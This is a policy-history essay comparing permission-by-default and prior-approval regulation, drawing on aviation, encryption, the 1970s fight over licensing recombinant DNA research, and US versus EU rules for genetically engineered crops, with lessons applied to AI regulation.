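Some writers think it is a mistake to ask whether permission by default or prior approval is better in general. They say a rule's effects depend less on that choice than on what triggers the rule, who bears the burden of proof, what deadlines apply and what the rule covers. The best choices may therefore differ from one technology to the next.

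In American aviation, approval of aircraft and approval of fares served different purposes, so Congress could keep one and end the other. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 let the Secretary of Commerce register and inspect aircraft, rate pilots and set safety rules, according to Legal History Blog's *Aviation, 1903-1948* (2022). From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board also decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress voted in 1978 to end the controls on routes and fares, but airliners still need safety certificates.

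The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of large technology companies, makes a similar point about proposals to license artificial intelligence models. It considers "do we need an FDA for AI?" a crude question and prefers to ask how regulation before products are sold can keep up with a changing market.

### Three ways of matching the rule to the technology

Larouche and Yu start from the cost of finding out whether an invention does harm. Under prior approval, the maker pays in advance for tests. Under permission by default, people learn from use, and those who get hurt bear part of the cost. The choice between them depends on who can find out most cheaply and what happens when they are wrong.

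Larouche and Yu think prior approval and permission by default each work only under certain conditions. Prior approval suits products that resemble the ones lawmakers had in mind. Lawmakers wrote drug law for mass-produced medicines, so it doesn't fit treatments tailored to a single patient well. They wrote aviation law for crewed commercial aircraft and hobbyists' models, so it had trouble covering drones. Permission by default needs competition, because customers can't signal that they dislike a product if the only alternative is to go without. It also needs effective liability rules, which lawmakers weakened for online services. Even when both conditions are met, many small steps can add up to a serious risk without anyone reconsidering the default. Larouche and Yu call this "risk creep" and think social networks had reached that point by the 2010s.

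Larouche and Yu's alternative is "responsible innovation", in which firms, officials and other affected groups discuss a technology's effects while its makers are still designing it. This requires firms that are willing to talk and authorities with enough expertise to follow. Relying on willing firms is a serious weakness, since those that most need controlling may be the least willing. Larouche and Yu themselves mention the backlash from large platforms against the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which depends partly on the platforms' cooperation.

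Susan Dudley, an economist who once headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations, starts from existing law. In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), she asks whether a new technology's risks are so novel that they need an entirely new framework, or whether existing principles and authorities can handle at least some of them. Her cases are commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet. American policymakers created new bodies for aviation, divided biotechnology products among existing agencies in 1986, and left most internet business to general law.

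Dudley's question resembles Dickinson's argument that general law is usually enough, but existing law can also be strict. A company that makes a drug with a new genetic technique still needs FDA approval, because the old drug statute covers the resulting drug. Dudley seems closer to Thierer on the purpose of regulation. In a 2025 column, summarized by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, she wrote that institutions should accommodate innovation rather than obstruct it.

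The third version starts from the technology's physical and economic features. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, compares four technologies. The table shows how Vermeer classifies them, treating genetic engineering as it stood in the 1970s.

| Technology | Serious safety or security risk | Civilian and military uses | High barriers to entry | Physical assets to control |
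|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Yes | Falling over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer draws three recommendations from these cases. Governments should consider strict international control where a technology is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical materials. They can mostly leave a low-risk technology to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. For a technology that is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer suggests guidelines from scientific bodies that researchers trust, modeled on those for recombinant DNA.

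Encryption shows what can go wrong when the form of control does not fit the technology. In the 1970s, academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding such research. The government then treated encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the stronger ones. In response, manufacturers built weak "export-grade" options into common standards. American firms lost sales to foreign rivals, while determined foreign users got strong encryption anyway. The government lifted most of the restrictions within a few years of a critical National Academies report in 1996, but the weak options stayed in use and were still causing security flaws in 2015. The controls probably did slow the worldwide spread of strong encryption, as intended.

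The export rule took a middle position between permission and prohibition by allowing weak products and restricting strong ones. This rewarded companies for making their products less secure, so a middle position does not guarantee a good fit with the technology.

### What makes approval workable

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the clearest list of conditions. It defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses a firm's test results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Its list and Vermeer's largely come down to four conditions.

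One condition is that there are few enough producers for the regulator to know them. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval depends partly on a concentrated industry, though they say nobody has proved it. It also helps if firms regularly seek approval for new products. Drug companies earn more from new products than old ones, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. A programmer who releases an encryption tool once and for free has no such reason to stay on good terms with a regulator.

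Approval is also easier when there is a physical thing to control. The United States tried to keep nuclear knowledge to itself after 1945, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Later efforts concentrated on things that inspectors could track, such as nuclear material, weapons tests and missiles. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten that have ever acquired it, including South Africa, which gave it up. Alliances and treaties probably helped too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much controlling materials achieved by itself.

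The third condition is a test that predicts harm. Drug reviewers know from decades of research to look for liver damage, and they have standard ways to measure it. But even good tests miss rare harms. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people has about a 74 percent chance of seeing no such death (0.9999 to the power of 3,000). If two million people then take the drug, about 200 will die from it. Regulators therefore need to keep monitoring drugs after approval, which they often neglect to do. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

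The last condition is agreement on what counts as harm. Almost everyone feared nuclear war. Like Berg, Vermeer thinks Asilomar worked partly because of the narrow scope that Hurlbut criticizes. Both sides may be right, since leaving out divisive questions makes agreement easier but doesn't answer them. When a scientist in China announced the first babies with edited genomes in 2018, the argument was also about ethics, and leading scientists disagreed even on whether to call for a moratorium.

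The AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024) points out that regulators must also agree on what counts as a benefit. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, but Japan's regulator rejected it and Europe's recommended against it. Few doctors prescribed the drug, and Larouche and Yu use the case to show that approval doesn't guarantee a market.

These conditions depend partly on the law, not only on the technology. American drug companies need "investigational new drug" status before they test a product on people, so the FDA knows about the trials. Insurers also discourage unapproved products by declining to pay for them. A regulator might therefore be able to make approval workable where it isn't yet. Defenders of permission by default could reply that expensive tests help create the small, concentrated industry that approval needs, while putting new firms at a disadvantage.

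Choosing what should trigger control is also difficult. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* recommends regulating a technology's effects rather than the technology itself. Courts can do this because they act after the effects appear. An authority that decides before sale has to rely on something it can see in advance, such as a product's intended use or the strength of its encryption. Any such stand-in will catch some harmless products and miss some harmful ones.

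### Will graded rules tighten or empty out?

Supporters of permission by default object that graded rules tend to grow stricter until they amount to full approval. Once a law has a category for risky products, officials can add to it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires makers to assess "high-risk" uses of artificial intelligence against set requirements before sale, though they don't need a license. The European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list. American rules for drugs and industrial chemicals both began by requiring makers only to notify regulators, and later required them to get approval first.

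They also object that officials write such rules by analogy with older technologies. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) compares this to Britain's red flag laws, which required a person carrying a warning flag to walk ahead of early motor vehicles. AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* argues that risk-management rules presume known consequences and measurable risks, which a new technology may not have.

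The reply to the first complaint is that tightening isn't automatic. Congress changed the drug and chemical laws by open votes, and it loosened the rules for airline fares. Lawmakers can also write limits into a rule. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), which favors waivers and conditional approvals, points to a 2004 law on commercial space launches. Companies need a license to launch, which protects people on the ground, but Congress barred most passenger safety rules for a fixed period, which it has extended several times. The second complaint is harder to answer. If nobody can measure a risk, a rule graded by risk is partly guesswork, although that is also a problem for anyone who claims the risk is small.

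Critics of permission by default worry instead that companies and officials will weaken a graded rule with exemptions. The AI Act also lets makers avoid the high-risk requirements by showing that a particular system isn't high-risk, which firms have a strong incentive to do. Voluntary duties can be even less effective. According to CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, many companies joined a US government program for sharing information about cyber threats, but few shared anything useful.

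Full approval, like graded rules, can become a formality. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated part of its review of the Boeing 737 Max to Boeing's own engineers. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software pushed their noses down. In its report, a House committee criticized the agency for relying too much on that delegation.

One remedy is to control something the firm can't do without. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* attributes the FDA's power to its control over access to the market. Another remedy is to make it safer for companies to be honest. CSIS describes an American aviation program in which companies send incident reports to Mitre, a nonprofit research organization, which shares them anonymously. Companies have less to fear from reporting because they don't have to give the information directly to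 rivals or regulators.

Both replies depend on a competent regulator. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, suggests avoiding overregulation for now while building the government's capacity to regulate well later. That could help with both objections, because well-informed officials are less likely to write rules out of fear or to accept a weak claim to an exemption. But legislators have to fund this expertise before a problem is visible, when voters are unlikely to demand it.

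The view also has a weakness, because its supporters can say after any failure that the rule did not fit the technology. For the view to be useful, they have to say beforehand which conditions matter and check whether those conditions hold.

### Questions that divide the three views

The three views disagree on at least six questions that historical cases can help answer.

- Did evidence or politics decide the rule? In the late 1970s, Congress considered licensing recombinant DNA research and then dropped the idea. If it did so mainly because new experiments showed less danger, that supports people who trust societies to learn as they go. If lobbying did most of the work, Wright's account looks better.
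- What did approval cost, and what did it gain? Defenders of permission by default count the products that never appeared, and critics count the harms avoided. People who want rules to fit the technology also ask whether a different trigger would have prevented the same harm more cheaply. Genetically engineered crops allow a comparison, because the United States and Europe treated similar products differently.
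- Does approval survive foreign competition? In satellite imaging, the dispute is over whether American licensing kept sensitive pictures off the market or only sent buyers elsewhere.
- Who chose the default? Thierer credits deliberate American policy for the freedom of internet companies, while Collingridge's followers suspect that nobody decided. For social media, the answer depends on whether lawmakers in the 1990s had anything like it in mind.
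- When does a regulator's inaction become binding? Laboratories could reasonably rely on the FDA's decision to leave their own genetic tests alone, but if reliance alone settles the matter, an agency can lose a power by being patient.
- What does a late reversal take? If clear evidence of harm is usually enough, starting with permission by default is fairly safe. If it also takes a disaster, a ready substitute or a weakened industry, then the first choice matters much more.

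## Did evidence or politics end the plan to license recombinant DNA research?

In the spring of 1977, the Carter administration, leading members of both houses of Congress and many biologists agreed that all recombinant DNA research in the United States should come under federal law. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977), legislation would probably take final shape "very soon". Eighteen months later the bills had failed, and private laboratories could still do the research without federal approval. The order of events helps show whether reassuring evidence or lobbying did more to defeat the bills.

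### The fear and the pause

To make recombinant DNA, researchers cut DNA at particular points with an enzyme that leaves ends that stick to other DNA cut the same way. They then put the joined DNA into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides and may make the protein it encodes. The usual bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. Biologists feared that someone might accidentally put a gene for a toxin, antibiotic resistance or cancer into the bacterium, and that it would then leave the laboratory in a worker's intestines.

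The worry began with one experiment. In 1971 Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts how a graduate student, Janet Mertz, described the plan at a summer course, and how her instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg and insisted that the work stop. Berg shelved it. There was already some evidence about SV40 in people, because the virus had contaminated early polio vaccine. The information available on several million recipients suggested no change in cancer rates, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. (Donald Fredrickson directed NIH during the controversy, so this is a participant's account.)

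By 1973 a new enzyme had made splicing much easier, and biologists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until the risks had been better assessed. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The signers also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

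Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that everyone kept to the pause although nobody had the power to enforce it. Grace lists the small size of the field and the cooperation of funders among the reasons. Some Europeans suspected a trick. The Zurich biologist Charles Weissmann reported hearing that the Americans were creating a "closed shop", in which they would exploit their early results while everyone else held back (quoted in Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). The pause was probably easier to keep because it lasted only about seven months and covered a narrow set of experiments.

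### Asilomar and the lawyers

The Asilomar conference of February 1975 had to decide how to end the pause. On the second day, one panel proposed an elaborate set of safety categories. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked which of its members had handled organisms capable of causing epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end the pause without such categories. The British biologist Sydney Brenner answered by asking whether anyone believed the work carried no hazard. Brenner also promoted "biological containment", the use of microbes that cannot survive outside the laboratory.

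On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability to the scientists. One of them, Roger Dworkin, suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their experiments. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The organizers spent the night drafting a statement, and the next day only four or five people voted against it, including Watson. One day later, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support.

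So the wish to keep regulators out influenced the rules before anyone had much evidence about the danger. Anderson and a colleague did present some reassuring experiments, which suggested that K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, seldom passed its DNA to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for people to take in such points.

### Rules that followed the money

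NIH issued its full guidelines on June 23, 1976. They assigned each kind of experiment to one of four levels of physical containment.

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary benches and good practice, with no special engineering |
| P2 | Limited access, and safety cabinets for work that throws off fine droplets |
| P3 | Controlled entry, and lower air pressure inside so that air flows inward |
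| P4 | An isolated facility with sealed cabinets, where workers change clothes and shower before leaving |

The guidelines combined these levels with biological containment. Riskier experiments required a strain of *E. coli* so weak that at most about one cell in 100 million could maintain the new DNA outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built the first approved strain, which needed nutrients that the human gut does not supply. Cloning random pieces of mouse DNA required both a P3 laboratory and a weakened strain. NIH banned some experiments, including work with the genes of certain dangerous microbes and toxins and any deliberate release of recombinant organisms.

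But the rules were only a condition of NIH's grants, so a drug company could legally carry out every experiment on the banned list. In effect, NIH required prior approval only from its grantees, and private industry had permission by default.

The government's attempts to get industry to follow the guidelines by other means soon met opposition. In January 1977 the Patent Office offered faster review to inventors who declared that they followed the guidelines, but it excused departures that were "essential" to protect trade secrets or patent rights. Senator Dale Bumpers objected, and the office suspended most of the offer in March. Even grantees sometimes broke the guidelines, as a team at the University of California, San Francisco, did while racing to clone the insulin gene.

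Fredrickson chaired a committee of federal agencies that looked for an existing law to cover all recombinant DNA research. The workplace-safety statute exempted states as employers, and the new chemicals statute exempted substances made for scientific experiments. Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act let the government act against the spread of communicable disease, but only if officials could reasonably conclude that recombinant organisms might make people ill. Two environmental groups had petitioned the government in November 1976 to use that power. In April 1977 Fredrickson told senators that no law or combination of laws clearly covered all of the research, and that the committee wanted a new one (Fredrickson 1977, *Summary Statement*).

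### Cambridge writes its own law

Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing, which took place on the day NIH issued its guidelines, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*. One protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*. Vellucci asked what would happen when the laboratories' waste reached the sewers of a crowded city.

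The city council used its public-health powers to impose a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by four months. It also appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and Krimsky. According to Scheffler, the board saw itself as a citizens' court and required the researchers to show that the work was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". In January 1977 it recommended letting research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra precautions. The ordinance that followed banned P4 work and created a city biohazards committee. Because the ordinance applied throughout the city, it could cover a company that took no federal money.

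Researchers resented the ordinance. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT and one of the organizers of Asilomar, complained that the city forbade work that was "legal by NIH" standards. Harvard's Thomas Maniatis moved his experiments to Cold Spring Harbor in New York. The ordinance also gave universities a reason to want a federal law, because Congress could override future local rules.

### What the bills required

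Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's bill, S. 1217, on April 1, 1977. Under it, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), NIH's parent department, would have licensed every facility and registered every project. The bill covered all "production or use" of recombinant DNA, so nobody could have avoided it by arguing over whether their work was research or manufacturing.

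Kennedy's committee then rewrote the bill. HEW funded much of the research through NIH, and the senators did not want the same department to police it, so they gave the job to a new national commission. Most of its members had to be non-biologists. In the House, Representative Paul Rogers introduced H.R. 7897, the *Recombinant DNA Act* (1977), with sponsors from both parties.

| Bill | Regulator | Main controls | Stricter local rules |
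|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1217 as introduced, April 1977 | HEW | Licensed facilities, registered projects, inspections | Allowed if HEW found them at least as strict in practice |
| S. 1217 as rewritten, July 1977 | National commission of 11 people, 6 of them not biologists | Licenses the commission could revoke, about 50 inspectors, fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation | Allowed |
| H.R. 7897, June 1977 | HEW | Federal standards and inspections, with much of the review left to local biohazard committees | Allowed only if necessary to protect health or the environment |
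| Interim House bill, early 1978 | HEW | NIH's safety rules for everyone for two years, inspections, $5,000 civil penalty | Allowed only if necessary to protect health or the environment |

The figure for the fines comes from *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a Reason magazine article hostile to the plan. The Senate committee expected the commission, its staff and its inspectors to cost about $3.6 million in the first year.

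Other members of Congress wanted to rely on liability. Bumpers and Representative Richard Ottinger proposed making laboratories pay for any injury from recombinant DNA, whether or not they had been careless. The administration left lawsuits to state law. Environmental Law Reporter pointed out that licensing could then weaken liability, because a licensed laboratory could tell a court that its license showed the work was not "hazardous" and ask for a more lenient standard.

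### How the bills stalled

Scientific societies disliked the Senate bill most. Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis University biologist who had recently led the American Society for Microbiology, complained that it would create needless bureaucracy and give non-biologists too much control. But his allies were willing to accept rules from HEW if those rules were uniform and easy to revise.

Universities, the most powerful lobby in the fight, also lobbied for a federal law. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 institutions. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, a 1978 article in Harvard's student newspaper, reports that Harvard would back only a law that clearly overrode local rules. Harvard withdrew its support from Rogers's bill when an amendment softened the override. Kennedy, the bill's chief sponsor in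 the Senate, wanted cities to keep the right to be stricter.

New York's legislature passed its own bill restricting recombinant DNA research. Biologists led by Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University lobbied hard against it, and Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977 as a threat to academic freedom. The veto blocked one of the strict state measures that had made a uniform federal rule look urgent to researchers.

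Kennedy put off action on S. 1217 in September 1977. Xconomy attributes the failure in the House partly to animosity between Rogers, who chaired the subcommittee writing the bill, and Harley Staggers, who chaired the full committee. Burke Zimmerman, a House staff member who worked on the bills, wrote in his memo *The Recombinant DNA Act* that the drafts were also so detailed that opponents could attack them at many points, and that members buried them in procedural amendments. Zimmerman wanted a law and blamed many of the objections on scientists who misunderstood how such laws work. He also noted that nobody in the negotiations had disputed that the safety standards should be NIH's.

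Rogers and Staggers tried again in 1978 with a simpler bill that would have applied NIH's safety rules to everyone for two years. Fredrickson called it "the most promising solution yet proposed". The bill got through committee, but the House never voted on it. Harvard had such easy access to Staggers that he asked one of its lobbyists to draft a version, but staff members found errors in it and Rogers substituted another.

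Kennedy was losing interest by then. In May 1978 he and Senator Adlai Stevenson asked HEW to use Section 361 instead of legislation. HEW refused, saying its lawyers thought this might exceed its authority. Zimmerman had written a few months earlier that the approach would work legally, and that officials disliked it mainly because it might lead them to regulate other activities the same way.

### What the experiments showed

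While Congress argued, many scientists were losing their fear. Curtiss is the clearest example. In 1974 he had sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum urging tighter restrictions and pledged to stop some of his own experiments. In April 1977, after years of trying to weaken *E. coli*, he wrote to Fredrickson that putting foreign DNA into the K-12 strain posed no danger to people except in a few unusual cases. In his 1977 article *Legislative the Laboratories*, Walter Sullivan noted the irony that the legislation was advancing just as some of those who had raised the alarm became convinced the work could be safe.

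In June 1977 about 50 scientists, many of them specialists in infectious disease, met in Falmouth, Massachusetts. They reviewed studies in which volunteers swallowed K-12 and the bacteria soon disappeared from their intestines. Researchers had also added genes to K-12 that help other strains cause disease, and it still did not cause disease. The group agreed that adding foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic organism. Much of this evidence was not new. Fredrickson says one of the Asilomar panels had made similar calculations in 1975, so part of the change was that people who understood gut infections were now judging the evidence.

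The Falmouth conclusion concerned only one strain, K-12, and addressed less fully whether it might pass new genes to hardier bacteria or make a harmful protein during a brief stay in the gut. Wright argues that the summary given to the public and Congress left out the less reassuring parts of the discussion. Alarming evidence was reaching Congress too. In a letter from NIH (1977), Fredrickson told the geneticist Joshua Lederberg that members of Kennedy's staff had seen a new study as proof of a serious "loophole" in the guidelines, though the excitement soon passed.

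In September 1977 the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen and his colleague Annie Chang circulated evidence that living bacteria could cut and rejoin DNA from different species on their own. If such combinations already occurred in nature, the laboratory versions seemed less alarming. But Cohen and Chang had treated the bacteria to make them take up the foreign DNA, so the experiment did not show how often this happened in nature.

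NIH ran the most direct test. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin led a team that put the whole genome of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria in a P4 laboratory. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. Some preparations containing two linked copies of the viral genome did infect mice when injected, but they were far less infectious than the virus itself. Defenders of the research concluded that cloning a virus made it much safer to handle. Critics replied that the team had found a route to infection, even if an unlikely one. By the time Rowe and Martin published their main results in March 1979, no bill was still advancing.

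### How NIH loosened the rules

NIH proposed weaker guidelines in 1978, while the House bill was waiting for a vote. Pamela Lippe of the environmental group Friends of the Earth called the move purely political. Chira also quotes Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, who said NIH had no program to measure the risks. King also said Fredrickson had told a meeting that he wanted the changes in place before any law took effect. An NIH spokesman answered that the proposals were a year old and predated the current bills. Both accounts could be true, since an agency may believe its rules are too strict and also prefer to change them before Congress writes them into law.

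The new guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted about a third of recombinant DNA experiments and lowered the containment level for many others. A year later, NIH moved most of the remaining work with K-12 down to P1. By 1982 the exemptions covered roughly 80 to 90 percent of experiments, and NIH had replaced the outright bans with case-by-case approval. Baltimore and another biologist, Allan Campbell, wanted to make the whole system voluntary, but NIH rejected that. Europe loosened its rules too, and an expensive high-containment laboratory that European governments had built in Heidelberg soon became obsolete.

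This loosening is the best evidence for the view that societies can learn as they go. NIH began with strict rules, learned that the common experiments were less dangerous than it had assumed, and relaxed the rules for those experiments first. A statute with detailed containment levels might have been much harder to adjust, although all the main bills would have let officials revise the standards.

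### What decided it

The evidence from Falmouth bears on how strict the rules should be, not on whom they should cover. If K-12 is harmless, universities and drug companies should both be able to use it on an ordinary bench. But that would be no reason to require approval for an experiment with a dangerous virus at a university and not at a drug company. The new evidence explains why NIH relaxed its guidelines much better than it explains why Congress left industry outside them.

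Britain had access to the same evidence but still regulated recombinant DNA work in industry. Its general workplace-safety law already applied to private laboratories, and from August 1978 regulations under that law required anyone planning such work to notify the authorities first. British ministers could do this without a new act of Parliament, whereas American officials had to get a bill through both chambers of Congress, and opponents could defeat it by delaying it.

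The dates also suggest that evidence did not act alone. Kennedy's committee issued its stricter version of S. 1217 in July 1977, a month after Falmouth. House leaders were still pushing a bill in the middle of 1978, when the reassuring findings were well known. They failed mainly because of the dispute over local rules and the shortage of time. But evidence mattered a great deal indirectly. It turned respected scientists against strict controls, gave them an argument to make to senators, and made delay look harmless. If the early experiments had made mice or laboratory workers sick, Harvard's quarrel with Kennedy would probably not have been enough to stop a law.

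Permission by default dates from June 23, 1976, when NIH made its guidelines a condition of its grants and had no power to go further. Congress confirmed it in 1977 and 1978 by failing to act. Scheffler, following Wright, calls this a "non-decision", which seems fair for Congress as a whole, although some of the people who blocked the bills intended that result.

### What might have carried licensing

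The plan to license recombinant DNA research came closest to succeeding between April and July 1977. The administration had a bill, the Senate committee had approved a version of it, and Rogers had support from both parties. A short bill that only extended NIH's safety rules to everyone might have passed that spring. Rogers and Staggers offered one a year later, after the alarm had faded. HEW could also have used Section 361 without waiting for Congress, though it would have risked losing in court.

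Licensing also lacked support from the companies it would have covered. Genentech, the first major firm built on recombinant DNA, was only a year old in 1977, and Biogen did not yet exist. A few years later, some of these firms came to like having settled rules. When Biogen was looking for an American laboratory in 1980, one of its investors warned that Cambridge would restrict its work. But in Cambridge "the battle [...] has been fought", according to an internal document that Scheffler found, while other towns had no rules and nobody knew what they might do.

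Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen helped revive it. The company agreed to inspections, health monitoring and fees. It refused an annual review of its permit because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building that the city could then shut down. The council passed a revised ordinance in April 1981 that required an annual inspection instead. A rival firm, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighboring Somerville, which had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to a meeting, Somerville refused a permit, and the firm eventually moved to Cambridge.

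Similarly, banks wanted to see that a company already had the city's approval, because a biotechnology laboratory was expensive to build and hard to convert to other uses. The industry's trade association later gave towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's, and by 2024 about 90 communities in Greater Boston had passed their own rules.

This shows that prior approval can coexist with a thriving industry if companies know the terms in advance, but not that the rules caused the industry to thrive. Biogen also wanted to be near MIT and Harvard, and California's industry grew just as impressively while Genentech and its neighbor Cetus chose towns where they expected less interference. Still, firms that accepted licenses from a city council might have accepted them from HEW, especially if a federal license protected them from further local rules. By the time they were ready to do so, Congress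 was no longer pursuing the plan.

### Oversight in 2026

*Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), a National Academies report, says the NIH guidelines that NIH now proposes to replace are still the backbone of American biosafety oversight. They bind institutions through their funding, while crops and other products come under separate laws. Licensing did arrive for one part of the field. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress tightened the controls on a list of dangerous microbes and toxins, and laboratories must now register with the government before possessing any of them, whoever pays for the work. Federal policies from 2012 and 2014 required institutions to review certain government-funded experiments that others could misuse, and a 2017 framework added a review before the government funded work that could make a pathogen more likely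 to cause a pandemic. A single policy issued in May 2024 replaced all three and took effect in May 2025. That same month President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes pathogens more harmful, until they had a stricter policy. A bill before Congress, the Risky Research Review Act, would create a national board to judge high-risk experiments before they receive federal money. The board would have more power than NIH's committees but no authority over companies that pay for their own research.

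## What did prior approval cost and gain for genetically engineered crops?

NIH wrote its guidelines mainly for laboratories. By the mid-1980s companies wanted to plant engineered crops in open fields, and governments had to decide who could give permission. The United States and the European Community, which later became part of the European Union (EU), had much the same evidence but chose different rules. Comparing them is the nearest thing to an experiment on the benefits and drawbacks of prior approval.

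But the experiment compares two kinds of approval. American developers have needed federal approval before planting most engineered crops since 1987. The two systems differed in what triggered review and in how many governments had to agree.

### The product or the process

In 1984 a White House working group asked whether laws meant for ordinary plants, foods and drugs could also cover engineered ones, and it decided that they mostly could. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) divided products among existing agencies by use: food and drugs went to the FDA, microbial pesticides to the EPA, and plants to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The group reasoned that agencies could apply existing laws at once, and that no single new law would suit products as different as vaccines and corn. It also wanted to avoid "impeding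 the growth of an infant industry".

This approach is called product-based because the trigger is what a product is and its intended use. Europe adopted a process-based trigger, which depends on how the organism was made. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) covered any organism whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Nobody could release one, even in a small field trial, without an authority's written consent. The governments reasoned that living things can reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects may be irreversible. They exempted older techniques with a long safety record, such as mutating seeds with radiation.

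In practice, whether an American crop needed approval also depended partly on how it was made. USDA's power came from laws against plant pests (organisms that injure plants). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), the department's 1987 rule covered a plant if its developer had used material from a plant pest, as most then did. A company could avoid the permit by not using such material. The lawn-care company Scotts did this with a herbicide-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass, and in 2011 USDA concluded that its plant-pest rules did not cover the grass.

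| Plant | Does planting need USDA's approval? (pre-2020 rules, now restored) | Does planting need approval in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Potato from ordinary crossing | No | No |
| Barley that breeders altered with radiation | No | No |
| Grass with an added gene but no plant-pest DNA | No | Yes |
| Corn with an added gene and some plant-pest DNA | Yes | Yes |
| Tomato with a small edit to one of its own genes | Usually no | Yes, until July 2028 |

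According to the National Academies, a 1987 report by their research council found no unique risks in organisms made with recombinant DNA and advised regulators to look at an organism's traits and surroundings. This supports a product-based trigger, but it doesn't show that the rule should be lenient. Conventional breeding can also go wrong. American breeders released the Lenape potato in the 1960s and withdrew it in 1970 because it contained too much of a natural toxin, and neither trigger would have caught it. Canada took the principle further and reviews plants with novel traits regardless of how breeders made them.

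### One corn in two systems

A corn called 1507 went through both systems. Pioneer and a Dow subsidiary gave it a bacterial gene for a protein that kills certain caterpillars and made it tolerant to a herbicide. Because some of the added DNA came from plant pests, the corn needed USDA's consent.

USDA required developers to get a permit for field trials or, for some crops after 1993, only to notify the department. To sell seed freely, a developer then had to petition for "nonregulated status" with data showing that the plant was unlikely to act as a pest. The makers of 1507 petitioned in May 2000, and USDA agreed in June 2001. The EPA registered the insect-killing protein as a pesticide in May 2001.

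The rules for food were looser. In May 1992 the FDA announced that it would treat food from engineered plants like other food. A developer needed approval only if the plant contained an added substance that differed significantly from those already in food. Otherwise the developer judged the food's safety and could consult the agency voluntarily. This was permission by default, with the usual liability for selling unsafe food. Some FDA scientists had objected to an earlier draft, arguing that engineering and ordinary breeding carried different risks, but a federal court upheld the policy in 2000. Companies have generally consulted the FDA anyway, partly because food buyers expect it. The makers of 1507 finished their consultation in May 2001.

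In Europe, the makers of 1507 applied through Spain in 2001 for permission to sell the seed for planting. The 1990 directive set short deadlines. A national authority had 90 days to review an application, not counting time spent waiting for more data. If it was satisfied, other governments had 60 days to object. Silence counted as agreement, but a single unresolved objection sent the case to the European Commission and a committee of national governments.

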